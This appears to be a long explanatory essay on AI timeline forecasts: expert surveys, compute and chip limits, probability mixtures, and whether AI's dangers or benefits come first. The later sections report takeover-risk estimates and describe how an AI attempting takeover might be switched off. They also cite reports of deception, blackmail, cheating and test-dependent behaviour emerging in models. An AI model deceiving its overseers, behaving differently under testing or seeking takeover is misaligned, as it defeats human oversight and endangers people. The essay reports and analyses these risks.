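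| Forecasters | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

AI researchers overall were almost as likely to name a date more than 75 years away as one 10 to 25 years away, while those working on AGI strongly favoured the nearer range. The AGI researchers may have understood the subject better, or people who expected AGI soon may have been more likely to work on it. Some groups contain only a handful of predictions, so the exact percentages are unreliable.

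AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a version of the same collection without duplicates and survey averages, which leaves 65 predictions. The median distance from the prediction to the predicted date was about 30 years. That distance was about the same for predictions made before 2000 as for later ones, which fits Bostrom's receding date. But most of the predictions were made within 20 years of one another, so there was little time for the distance to change. AI Impacts also found that the dates in public statements were roughly a decade earlier than those in surveys of similar people, perhaps because someone who expects AI soon has more reason to write a book about it.

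A predicted date that recedes by a year every year doesn't prove bias. Someone who believes AI has a constant 3.4% chance of arriving each year should answer "twenty years" in 1956, in 1976 and in every other year until it arrives. But a long wait is evidence against that belief. At 3.4% a year, the chance of AI not arriving between 1956 and 2016 is only one in eight, so anyone who held this view throughout should have wondered whether the rate was too high.

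If forecasters do pick twenty years for convenience, a bare assertion of "twenty years" is weak evidence about when AI will come, and ten people who agree on the date may be hardly better evidence than one. But this isn't evidence for an earlier date, because AI could still be three years away or three hundred. The objection also doesn't apply to a forecaster who reaches twenty years through an argument that others can check. Bostrom likewise points out that past overprediction doesn't show that AI is impossible or will never be developed.

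The incentives have changed since Bostrom wrote. A forecaster who wants attention in 2026 would do better to say "two years", because "twenty years" attracts little notice among people who follow AI. A twenty-year forecast still protects the forecaster's reputation for a long time. One remedy is to make predictions that others can check sooner, as Erdil did with predictions for 2027 about video games and laundry-folding robots.

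Bostrom's remark also includes a rough test for nearer dates. Most technologies that will have a big effect within five or ten years are already in limited use, and those that will reshape the world within fifteen probably exist as laboratory prototypes. In 2014 this test was a strong objection to predictions of AGI by 2020. It is a much weaker objection now that AI agents write production code and complete freelance projects, although people can reasonably disagree about whether today's models are prototypes of superintelligence.

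### Forecasters who still expect about two decades or more

The best-known evidence for a far date is a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025). It reports a 10% chance that machines will outperform humans at every task by 2027 if science continues undisrupted. The median dates were 2047 for that milestone and 2116 for all occupations becoming fully automatable.

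A year earlier, the 2022 survey had put these dates at 2060 and 2164, so the first moved 13 years closer and the second 48. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) argue that the second date is later because the occupations question requires economic deployment as well as capability. That is doubtful, because the question is about when occupations become *automatable*, and a job can be automatable long before any employer automates it. Sarma and colleagues add that reframing the question can move the answer by 10 to 15 years, even with the same definition.

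Asking researchers about past progress instead of a date implies a much longer wait. The economist Robin Hanson asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level ability their own subfield had covered in the previous 20 years. According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, most answered 10% or less. At a steady pace, 10% in 20 years implies 200 years for the whole distance. A researcher may therefore describe progress that implies a date centuries away and still name the 2040s when asked for a year, so few of them probably had a worked-out forecast in mind.

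Although the survey appeared in a journal in October 2025, the researchers answered it in October 2023, before the first reasoning models. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still treated it as the most recent large survey. A new edition might well give earlier dates, because the dates moved so far between 2022 and 2023, but one year's change is a poor basis for guessing how much earlier.

Newer panels are smaller and give people longer to think. The Forecasting Research Institute began a recurring panel of experts in June 2025, and *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and wrote over 460,000 words explaining their answers in the first three rounds. This partly answers Karnofsky's complaint about off-the-cuff replies. The institute's 2026 update still put the median date for its demanding version of AGI at 2050, assuming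 AGI arrives before 2100, so hasty answers don't fully explain the far date.

One of the panel's most quoted results is hard to interpret. *Introducing LEAP* reports that the average expert gave a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, in which AI would compress years of research into days or weeks, and a 28% chance of "slow" progress. But as *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) points out, the survey question was what percentage of the panel would choose each description at the end of 2030, which is different from the chance that the description is true. An expert certain of moderate progress might still expect a quarter of the panel to call it rapid, and would then answer 25% despite giving rapid progress no chance.

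#### Chips, experience and missing ideas

Erdil's 2025 median for the full automation of remote work was 2045, mainly because Erdil doubted that there would be a software-only explosion. Without one, progress depends on how quickly companies can add chips and data. Patel (2025), in *Timelines June 2025*, shared some of this caution. The computing power used to train leading models had been growing more than fourfold a year, but Patel argued that limits on chips, electricity and money would prevent this from continuing past 2030. After that, Patel expected progress to come mostly from better algorithms, so the yearly chance of AGI would fall sharply.

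If training compute grows fourfold a year, it increases about a thousandfold in five years. If growth then slows to 1.5 times a year (an invented figure), the next thousandfold increase takes 17 years. On these assumptions, a forecaster who thought in mid-2025 that full automation needed a millionfold increase would have expected it around 2047, or around 2030 if a thousandfold was enough. No one knows how large an increase is needed, and better algorithms reduce it every year, so uncertainty about this one number can produce both near and far forecasts.

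Patel's other reason for caution was that AI models didn't learn on the job. Patel compared using them to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next one written notes, a method that would teach no one to play. Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn white-collar work as easily as a person does. Ryan Greenblatt replied that models were worse than people at judging their own work and learned less from each example, but were improving at both. By November 2026 Patel expected much faster progress. This doesn't refute the earlier argument about compute, but it shows that a person can point to an apparently fundamental obstacle and stop finding it persuasive within 18 months.

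Some sceptics expect a longer wait because they think the present approach lacks essential ideas. On this view, language models have learned many human concepts but can't form new ones as people do, and someone must first discover how new concepts are formed. More money quickly buys chips but does far less to speed up deep thinking about intelligence. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, has said that human-level AI will take "at least a decade and probably much more" because researchers haven't yet met all the problems. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* gives a related reason to doubt a fast feedback loop: coding may not be what holds AI research back, and current systems haven't shown that they can invent new architectures or spot the important conceptual problems.

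An argument from missing ideas can't support a precise date. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish progress by "grind", meaning hard work and money, from progress by insight. People forecast grind fairly well, but insight is harder to forecast, and mathematicians rarely try to predict when someone will solve a famous problem. If AI needs three unknown insights, finding them all could take forty years or only four. AI may also find some of them itself. Epoch AI's October test, in which models recovered at most 15% of the gain from a human invention, suggests that it isn't yet good at this. However, the Millennium Prize result shows that models can solve problems that people had failed to solve for decades.

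A forecaster can also expect AGI soon but superintelligence much later. In *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander estimates the gap between AGI and an AI that could produce a century of technological progress in one year if it controlled its own laboratories and factories. He gives a 25% chance that the gap is under two years, 50% that it is under ten and 75% that it is under fifty. If AGI arrived in 2030, these odds would put the median for the stronger system in 2040 and leave a 25% chance that it comes after 2080. His main reason for allowing so much time is that new technology normally requires many people to tinker with the previous generation before anyone sees how to build the next.

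### How earlier forecasts turned out

*Forecasting transformative AI* quotes a 2016 Open Philanthropy finding that AI hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that people commonly exaggerate how much there was. A 1972 survey described in *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* supports this. Respondents divided fairly evenly between expecting human-level AI in 20 years, in 50 years and in more than 50 years. Those who said 20 years were plainly wrong. ChatGPT appeared 50 years after the survey, in 2022, so whether those who said 50 were roughly right depends on what counts as human-level AI.

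Few other long-range forecasts of AI can be scored. Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses, and note that leading benchmarks often reach their maximum scores within two years of release. Such benchmarks can't test how well anyone forecasts 20 years ahead. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, have shown their skill on several years of questions about geopolitics, but that skill may not carry over to forecasting a new technology over decades. Armstrong and Sotala point to research showing that experts do well when they get prompt feedback, which people who forecast AGI don't get.

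Shorter-range forecasts have a better record than stories of hype suggest. In an earlier survey, in 2016, Grace asked researchers when AI would reach 32 specific milestones. After the release of ChatGPT, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged the forecasts "just right" overall, while admitting that the scoring was hard and subjective. ChatGPT may have shocked the public without being far ahead of what researchers had predicted six years earlier.

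Forecasts for 2025 were also fairly accurate in some areas. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast was mostly right on five benchmarks related to AI research. On one of these, a set of open-ended machine-learning problems called RE-Bench, *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* reports that forecasters had expected AI to close most of the gap between its 2024 performance and the best human performance during 2025. By the middle of that year, a model with a total budget of 32 hours had beaten the median human expert. These forecasters were hardly typical, however. Epoch AI roughly describes them as junior AI professionals who expected AI to match people by 2040 and thought the consequences might be terrible.

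The next period surprised far more people. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it by less, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Even Todd, who was more bullish than most, had predicted that AI would score only 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026. Models had reached 94% by September.

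The errors were smaller on some measures of actual use. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Revenue passed the forecast about six months early, which is a real miss but a much smaller one than expecting 32% and getting 94%. Mathematics is also unusually easy to train AI on because its answers can be checked. A forecaster who revises a date for superintelligence because of FrontierMath should ask how much of the surprise was specific to mathematics.

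### Whether near surprises should move a far date

Suppose a forecaster in April 2025 thought superintelligence required 20 more years of progress at the 2025 pace, and so expected it in April 2045. Over the next 18 months, AI made three years' worth of progress on the benchmarks the forecaster tracked. The revised date depends on how the forecaster explains the surprise.

| Explanation of the surprise | Progress still needed | New date |
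|---|---|---|
| The pace has doubled and will stay doubled | 17 years' worth | Spring 2035 |
| The pace doubled for a while and has returned to normal | 17 years' worth | Autumn 2043 |
| The benchmarks improved faster than AI's progress towards superintelligence | 18.5 years' worth | Spring 2045 |

The same forecasting miss can justify moving the predicted date of superintelligence by ten years, by 18 months or not at all. Only a lasting change of pace brings a far date much closer. METR's finding that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before is therefore more relevant than any single benchmark score, especially if AI is causing the acceleration and will continue to do so. If the speedup came from a burst of spending on chips, the date should move much less.

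Forecasters who know their forecasts have repeatedly been too slow, and who expect the same error again, should make a larger correction now rather than keep dates they expect to be too late. But the 18 months that Todd scored were in effect one episode, because the questions about mathematics, coding and revenue all depended partly on the same models getting better. A hundred misses in that period are therefore much weaker evidence of a permanent bias than a hundred misses spread over several decades.

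Always moving forecast dates closer would also have failed recently. In the 12 months to February 2026, the Metaculus median for AGI moved later. The AI Futures Project's dates also moved later during 2025, when measurable progress fell well short of the pace in *AI 2027*. Anyone who had treated that scenario as a forecast and moved its dates closer, to correct for the field's supposed habit of underestimating progress, would have made it less accurate.

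How much someone should change their forecast depends on why they chose a far date. Someone who reached 2045 by extending the old rate of improvement has good reason to bring the date forward, because that rate was too low. A sceptic who expects AI to stall until somebody invents a new way of learning has less reason to, since the present approach may produce faster progress on existing benchmarks before it stalls. That sceptic should still say in advance what AI won't be able to do without the new idea. If AI then does those things without it, the sceptic's reason for the far date no longer holds.

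## How one forecast can favour both an early and a late date

A person can consistently believe both that AI could transform the world within three years and that it will probably take more than ten. The first belief requires only a real chance of early arrival, while the second requires more than half of the probability to lie beyond ten years.

Toby Ord's forecast gives weight to both an early and a late date for transformative AI. In the essay on broad timelines that Forethought published earlier in 2026, Ord put the median date at 2038 and the 80% interval at 3 to 100 years away. That means a 10% chance that it arrives within three years and a better than even chance that it takes more than ten. Ord thinks much of the public dispute comes from people describing different parts of a distribution like this. People who fear AI and people who promote it talk about the next few years because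 so much would change if transformative AI came then. People who are more conservative about timelines talk about a wait of 10 to 20 years because that is more likely than a wait of just a few.

Ord also reproduces a forecast for top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) that Kokotajlo made in early 2026. It shows how wide a distribution can be even when the forecaster is known for short timelines. The most likely single year was 2028, but the forecast gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median was 2030, and the 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. Kokotajlo has since revised this forecast. In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues moved their medians for TED-AI about 1.5 years earlier, and the November update for 2027 was more aggressive still.

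Ord divides Kokotajlo's forecast by US presidential term. The last two columns below follow from Ord's figures by arithmetic.

| Period | Chance of arrival | Chance if it hasn't arrived earlier | Average chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 to January 2029 | 28% | 28% | About 10% |
| 2029 to 2033 | 35% | 49% | About 15% |
| 2033 to 2037 | 13% | 35% | About 10% |
| After January 2037 | 24% | n/a | At most 6% until 2050 |

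The last column is the average hazard rate, which rises and then falls. A falling hazard rate gives a forecast its long tail. The rate can fall because the forecaster infers from each uneventful year that AI is harder to build than it seemed, or because progress slows.

A forecast this wide is hard to refute quickly. Ord expects many people to dismiss the short-timelines view once 2027 has passed, because so many news outlets reported *AI 2027* as a sharp prediction. Yet in early 2026 Kokotajlo gave a 72% chance that TED-AI would not arrive before January 2029. If he and Ord had been forecasting the same milestone, three years without it would favour Ord's forecast by only 90 to 72, or 1.25 to 1. Its arrival within those years would favour Kokotajlo's by nearly 3 to 1.

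### Why disagreement widens a forecast

Ord's case for broad timelines rests partly on disagreement among well-informed people. For instance, the 2023 medians of Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil for automating remote jobs were up to 36 years apart. Anyone who adopts a narrow range around one of those dates must think the other two forecasters are very unlikely to be closer to the truth. But when two equally good forecasters disagree, each should expect the other to be closer about half the time. These forecasters also draw on evidence from different fields, and no one person is well placed to judge all of it.

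Different definitions of AGI explain some of the disagreement. But Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training, working in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

Most of these forecasters' own distributions are also wide. Ord points out that the three 2023 forecasts have the same lopsided shape, stretched by different amounts, and overlap a good deal despite their very different medians. In a collection of leading estimates that Epoch AI published that year, every 80% interval was at least 50 years wide. Forecasters often widen their distributions deliberately. The AI Futures Project's model gave the Automated Coder a 70% chance of arriving by January 2030 and a nearly 90% chance by January 2035. In August, the group's Brendan Halstead thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%.

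These two arguments overlap somewhat. Some forecasters have wide distributions because their peers disagree with them, so widening a forecast once for the disagreement and again for the width of everyone's distributions may count the same doubt twice.

The more serious objection is that averaging people's views can ignore strong recent evidence. A pool of the 2023 forecasts would include a date for remote work that Erdil had brought forward by nearly two decades by 2025. Even an average of up-to-date forecasts can move too little in response to new evidence. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that recent evidence raised one estimate of the chance of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a bit below 30%. If two forecasters both start at 15%, and each learns a different fact that on its own justifies moving to 30%,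 their average is 30%. Someone who knew both facts should be at 51%, provided the facts are independent, because each multiplies the odds by about 2.4.

A defender of broad timelines can reply that forecasters should compare notes before anyone averages their forecasts, and that much of the evidence isn't independent anyway. Many of the striking results of 2026 come from METR or Anthropic, and most forecasters have seen them. About three weeks after METR published its report on Anthropic, Kokotajlo and Erdil still disagreed widely. Strong evidence for an early date also leaves a late one quite possible. In Redwood's revised estimate, the probability that full automation comes after 2028 or never is still more than 70%.

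The podcaster Rob Wiblin took a similarly mixed view in July, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* The year's evidence had shortened Wiblin's timelines by about one year, and fully automated AI research in 2028 now seemed plausible. But Wiblin still saw "a very real chance" of a slower takeoff lasting until the mid-2030s.

According to Wiblin, four unanswered questions separate people who think superintelligence could arrive in 2028 from those who expect it 15 to 25 years from now:

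- How wide a range of skills does AI need before it can improve itself without people?
- Do current models lack something essential, such as the ability to learn from few examples?
- How far does training on tasks with checkable answers improve performance on other tasks?
- Would a shortage of computing power hold back automated researchers?

METR's later report bears on the last question but doesn't settle it. AI could arrive very soon if the answers are favourable, and could take decades if they aren't. A forecaster who doesn't know the answers should therefore give substantial probability to both an early and a late date, and may reasonably give less to the years in between.

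### A fast world and a slow world

A forecaster can express this kind of uncertainty precisely with a mixture. She describes two or more possible worlds, gives each a probability, and averages their forecasts using those probabilities as weights. The AI Futures Project does something similar when it combines the dates from its three methods using weights. In an example with invented numbers, AI has a 35% chance of arriving each year in the fast world and a 4% chance in the slow world, and the forecaster thinks the two worlds equally likely.

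The chance that AI has not arrived after *t* years is ½ × 0.65^*t* + ½ × 0.96^*t*. After three years this is ½ × 0.275 + ½ × 0.885, or 58%, so the chance of arrival within three years is 42%. The median wait is about 4.3 years.

Every year without AI is evidence for the slow world, where such years are much more common. If three years pass without AI, the probability of the fast world falls from 50% to 0.275 ÷ (0.275 + 0.885), or about 24%.

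| Years passed without arrival | Chance of the fast world | Chance of arrival in the next year | Median remaining wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 19.5% | 4.3 years |
| 1 | 40% | 16.5% | 5.9 years |
| 3 | 24% | 11% | 10.5 years |
| 5 | 12% | 8% | 13.7 years |
| 10 | 2% | 5% | 16.5 years |

In December 2026, this forecaster's median date is spring 2031. By December 2029, if AI still hasn't arrived, the median is mid-2040, so it has moved back about three years for every year that passed. The forecaster has kept every assumption and only learned which world is more likely, though an observer might think they were making excuses for a failed prediction.

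If the forecaster gives the two worlds equal odds, AI has only a 34% chance of taking more than ten years, so "it will probably take more than ten" would be false. If the forecaster instead gives the fast world a one in five chance, AI has a 24% chance of arriving within three years and a 53% chance of taking more than ten, which makes the claim true.

Simplifying the original mixture into a single world with the average hazard rate of 19.5% would be a mistake. The chance of arrival in the first year would stay the same, but the chance of waiting more than ten years would fall from 34% to 11%, because averaging the rates removes the slow world, the only one in which a late arrival is likely.

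Over three years, people will learn much more than whether AI has arrived. If AI is doing nearly all the research at the leading companies by the end of 2029, a forecaster should give the fast world much more than 24%, even though the milestone is late. If models still can't finish a month-long project without help by then, 24% may be too high.

### Why the chance may fall after 2030

In the mixture, the yearly chance is constant within each world and only the forecaster's beliefs change. But the chance within a world could also fall because, as Patel argued in 2025, progress has depended on computing power that can't keep growing at its recent pace.

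One reason is the cost of training systems. In *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov (2025) estimates that the computing power of the largest systems was growing 3.55-fold a year, largely because companies kept spending more. On that trend, a leading system would cost about $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030, more than the roughly $600 billion that Wiblin estimates the whole sector will invest in 2026. Once spending stops rising, compute can grow only as fast as chip performance per dollar improves, about 1.4-fold a year. Nesov calculates that training compute will grow about 2,000-fold from 2022 to 2028, and that the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050 at the slower rate.

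One reader of Nesov's post disputed the size of this slowdown, estimating that growth would continue at about 1.56-fold a year, which would cut the 22 years to about 17. Another expected that if compute slowed sharply by 2029, the effect on AI progress would become obvious only around 2031 or 2032, because companies take time to make full use of the chips they already have.

The supply of chips is another limit. AI companies have grown partly by taking chips and memory that would otherwise have gone into phones, computers and games consoles. Wiblin expects AI to absorb a huge share of all production by 2030, which would leave much less to divert. After that, growth would depend more on new factories, and the number of machines that print advanced chips is increasing by only about 20% a year. The leading AI companies could still grow somewhat by taking AI chips that would otherwise go to other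 buyers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the equivalent of 16 million H100 chips were operating worldwide at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million of them. Even if these companies took all the rest, their supply would grow only a little over fourfold, and they could do this only once.

Larger projects also take longer to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) estimates that a company can buy $1 billion of chips in about six months, but that a $10–30 billion data centre takes two to three years. At $300 billion, the industry may need a new chip factory, which takes four to five years. Investors will probably want to see what one stage earns before they pay for the next, so longer projects mean slower growth. Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase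 in compute adds about a year of delay, which would move a trillion-dollar cluster from around 2030 to around 2035. But builders can sometimes go much faster. xAI completed its Colossus data centre in 122 days, when one to two years was typical.

It is hard to say when these limits will take effect. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimated that the supply of chips would allow training runs 5,000 to 300,000 times larger than GPT-4's. If training runs grow fourfold a year, going from the lower figure to the higher one would take about three years.

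#### Growth in chips in 2026

Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. That is slower than the roughly sixfold growth of 2023, but still very fast. There are some signs of further slowing, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* also reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing capacity, so the growth in computing capacity understates how much more work the chips can do.

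Money may be closer to its limit. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their combined operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. After that, the companies would need savings, loans or new investors to fund further growth.

#### A model of slower compute growth

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much a slowdown in compute would delay progress on METR's time horizon.

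1. A model's time horizon depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms.
2. Companies find better algorithms by running experiments, so the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency soon settles at a fixed multiple of the growth rate of compute for experiments.
3. From 2019 to 2025, compute and time horizons both grew exponentially. Given the first two steps, the growth rate of the time horizon must be proportional to the growth rate of compute.

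If compute growth slows from fourfold to twofold a year, the logarithmic growth rate halves. A time horizon that had been doubling every seven months would then double every 14 months.

Whitfill and colleagues applied this to OpenAI's spending projections, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI that completes month-long tasks half the time would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, it would arrive seven years later than the old trend implies. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown.

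They tested part of the theory on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, in which the algorithms stay the same while the compute varies. The relationship between compute and time horizon was close to what they had assumed, but it flattened slightly for the largest models. If that flattening is real, the delays are longer, growing from two years to seven for week-long tasks.

The model's dates now look too late. If the 27-hour time horizon that METR reported in November 2026 keeps doubling at its recent pace, it will reach one working month, about 170 hours, around September 2027, before the projected slowdown starts. The comparison is rough because METR has changed its tasks. Anthropic's acceleration is also hard to reconcile with a model in which progress depends entirely on compute, unless Tadepalli is right about the extra compute for experiments.

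The model also excludes a software-only intelligence explosion. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues there is a good chance that compute limits won't prevent one. Nesov's argument has a similar exception, because investors would probably pay for the $770 billion system if AI had become a transformative commercial success by then. The slowdown is therefore most likely if AI has already disappointed, so it makes the late dates later but barely changes the early ones.

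Another invented example shows how this changes a forecast. One forecaster gives AI a 12% chance of arriving in each year from December 2026 onwards, if it hasn't arrived already. Another agrees until the end of 2030 but expects the chance to fall to 4% a year after that. Both give AI a 32% chance of arriving within three years, and their medians are only three years apart, in spring 2032 and spring 2035. But the first forecaster sees an 8% chance that AI will take more than 20 years, compared with 31% for the second.

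## Why forecasters give dangers and benefits different dates

In November 2026, Paul Christiano put the risk of an AI takeover within the next year closer to 10% than to 1%. Anthropic's Dario Amodei expects AI to transform medicine over the five to ten years after powerful AI arrives. Many people who worry about AI likewise expect the danger soon and the largest benefits later. By contrast, many sceptics expect AI to be useful for a very long time before it could threaten humanity, if it ever does.

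Either the dangers or the benefits of AI could come first. But uncertainty about when AI will reach some level of ability doesn't by itself explain why the good and bad consequences of that ability should come at different times.

### Why dangers might come first

Christiano gave his forecast to Patel as a private citizen, though he had recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. He thought the risk would be well above 10% if developers went full speed ahead without precautions. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved” in One Year*, reports two other figures from Christiano's lectures in Toronto that month. Christiano thought a takeover would be something like a coip flip on the fastest possible path. He also saw maybe a 20% chance that, within a year, misaligned AI would stop people from living normally because they were dead, enslaved or caught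 up in the collateral damage.

These figures are compatible because they measure different things. The coin-flip estimate assumes the most reckless path and has no deadline. The 20% includes outcomes other than takeover. The 10% covers only takeover within a year and allows for some chance that developers slow down.

Christiano gave a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year, assuming that nobody slows down. If only a superintelligence could take over, a 10% risk of takeover in that year means that a superintelligence built during the year would have at least a 30% chance of taking over before the year ended. That leaves almost no time between the arrival of superintelligence and the danger of takeover.

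Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano's view changed partly because AI systems had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month, and partly because of METR's findings about Anthropic. Both are much stronger evidence about how soon very capable AI could exist than about whether it would try to take over. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that, apart from the timing, Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016.

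In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei guesses that powerful AI would produce 50 to 100 years' worth of progress in biology within five to ten years. By powerful AI he means a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, which could run as millions of copies and work alone for days or weeks. If such a system arrived at the end of 2027, that progress would be complete between 2032 and 2037.

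Amodei reasons that perhaps one major discovery a year, often a new tool or technique, drives more than half of all progress in biology, and that more and better researchers could make such discoveries ten times as often. For example, scientists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. But he is very sceptical that biology could make a century of progress in a single year. Cells take days or weeks to grow, animal experiments can take months, and some experiments can't begin until others have finished.

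#### One actor or many

One argument for expecting dangers before benefits is that a harm may need only one person willing to cause it, while a benefit may need many people's consent. Suppose ten organisations each have a 50% chance of being ready to act within a year, at a constant hazard rate, whether the act is harmful or beneficial. If any one of them can cause a harm alone, the chance of harm reaches 50% in about five weeks. If all ten must cooperate to deliver a benefit, its chance reaches 50% after 3.9 years.

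This argument works well for a terrorist attack and a new hospital treatment, but not for some other pairs of dangers and benefits. A programmer can start using an AI assistant tonight without anyone's permission, whereas a dictator who wants to use AI to keep power still needs soldiers and officials, at least until machines can replace them.

Forecasters also tend to measure harms and benefits differently. A catastrophe is a single event, so it has a date. Medical benefits accumulate one drug at a time, so a forecaster can date a claim like "AI will transform medicine" only by choosing how much benefit counts as a transformation. Comparing the first disaster with the hundredth cure makes danger look early. It would be fairer to compare the first disaster with the first important cure, or the total harm with the total benefit by some year.

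#### Time to make AI safe

People who expect the dangers before the benefits usually think that making AI safe will take longer than making it powerful. Christiano told Patel that intruders with very little skill had recently got inside both OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems. Constantin said that fixing this would take at least months, and possibly six to twelve. Until then, if a company built a dangerous model and stopped to study it, someone else might steal the model and continue developing it. So on the current path, superintelligence might arrive before the companies have secured their computers.

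Security is probably an easier problem than control. Patel reports that Christiano gives no single current approach better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. If he is right, the most powerful systems could be dangerous as soon as they exist, but people would have to wait until they could trust them to get most of the benefits. People would not have to wait for the benefits of less powerful systems. AI might also shorten the delay by doing the safety research itself, as Christiano hopes, but people would then need a way to check its results.

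#### Software flaws that AI finds faster than people fix them

Project Glasswing shows how far a benefit can lag behind the ability that makes it possible. Anthropic launched the project in April 2026 to let security researchers use its strongest models to find flaws in important software, ideally before attackers do. The table combines figures from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) with later analyses from Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) and Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026).

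| Stage, as of 2 November 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Entries in Anthropic's public ledger | 7,349 |
| Entries left after removing duplicates and withdrawn reports | 5,276 |
| Of these, reported to software maintainers but not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Marked fixed in the ledger | 217 |
| Fixed by maintainers, on Anthropic's broader count | 629 |

Finding a possible software flaw with an AI model now takes little effort, but someone must still confirm that the flaw is real, work out how serious it is and write a fix that breaks nothing else. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) put the number of possible flaws at over 29,000 in October, of which staff had been able to review only about 6,000. An attacker with a similar model needs only one real flaw and can use it without anyone's permission.

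The ledger overstates the delay, though. Its 217 fixes exclude many that maintainers published without replying to Anthropic, which is why the broader count is almost three times as high. It also omits flaws that large companies such as Microsoft find and fix in their own products. Cornelißen also notes that VulnCheck, the security firm that interpreted the figures most harshly, sells vulnerability data itself.

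Many of the reports were also recent, since the ledger had only 2,736 entries in early September. But more than 2,000 of those were already unresolved, and the number marked fixed rose by only 15 in the next two months, so the newness of the reports can't explain the whole gap.

Some reports didn't deserve a fix. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, had looked at 34 of Anthropic's reports by early November. Poireault writes that 19 described no vulnerability and six described minor ones. Cornelißen's own much smaller project checks every finding before reporting it, and maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 reports. These results support the view that human checking is the bottleneck, and suggest that AI could bring the benefit forward considerably by getting better at checking its own findings.

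The ledger is therefore good evidence that AI's benefits can wait on human labour. It is not evidence that the harms have already arrived.

### Why benefits might come first

Useful work often requires much less ability than taking over the world. An AI that writes correct code on 60% of its attempts can save a programmer a lot of time, because the programmer can throw away the rest. An AI trying to overthrow a government would need to succeed at many steps in a row while people worked to stop it, and a single failure might lead them to switch it off. Useful but unreliable AI could therefore arrive years before any AI capable of a takeover.

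Companies also have strong reasons to build AI that helps people, since customers won't keep paying for a product that hurts them. But commercial pressure works best on faults that customers can see. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, his 2026 essay on AI's risks, Amodei describes training a model as more like growing something than building it. He lists deception, blackmail and cheating among the behaviours that have emerged, and warns that a serious problem could arise in training and go unnoticed in tests, because models can behave differently in different circumstances. A company could select carefully for helpfulness for years and still miss such a fault.

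Finally, people who discover an attack look for ways to stop the next one, whereas few people set out to stop a useful product from working. VulnCheck has found evidence of attackers using only two of 442 publicly catalogued flaws whose discovery is credited to Anthropic. Attackers may have used others secretly, but the count is some evidence that finding thousands of flaws doesn't automatically lead to thousands of break-ins. Amodei thinks defenders could keep up with AI-led attacks on computers if society invests enough in defense, but he is much less hopeful about biology.

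#### What sceptics expected in 2023

Much of the detailed evidence about sceptics' expectations comes from an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran over eight weeks in April and May 2023. Eleven participants were sceptical of catastrophic risk from AI and 11 were concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and the other two were experts in relevant fields. The concerned participants were all experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by people in the effective altruism movement.

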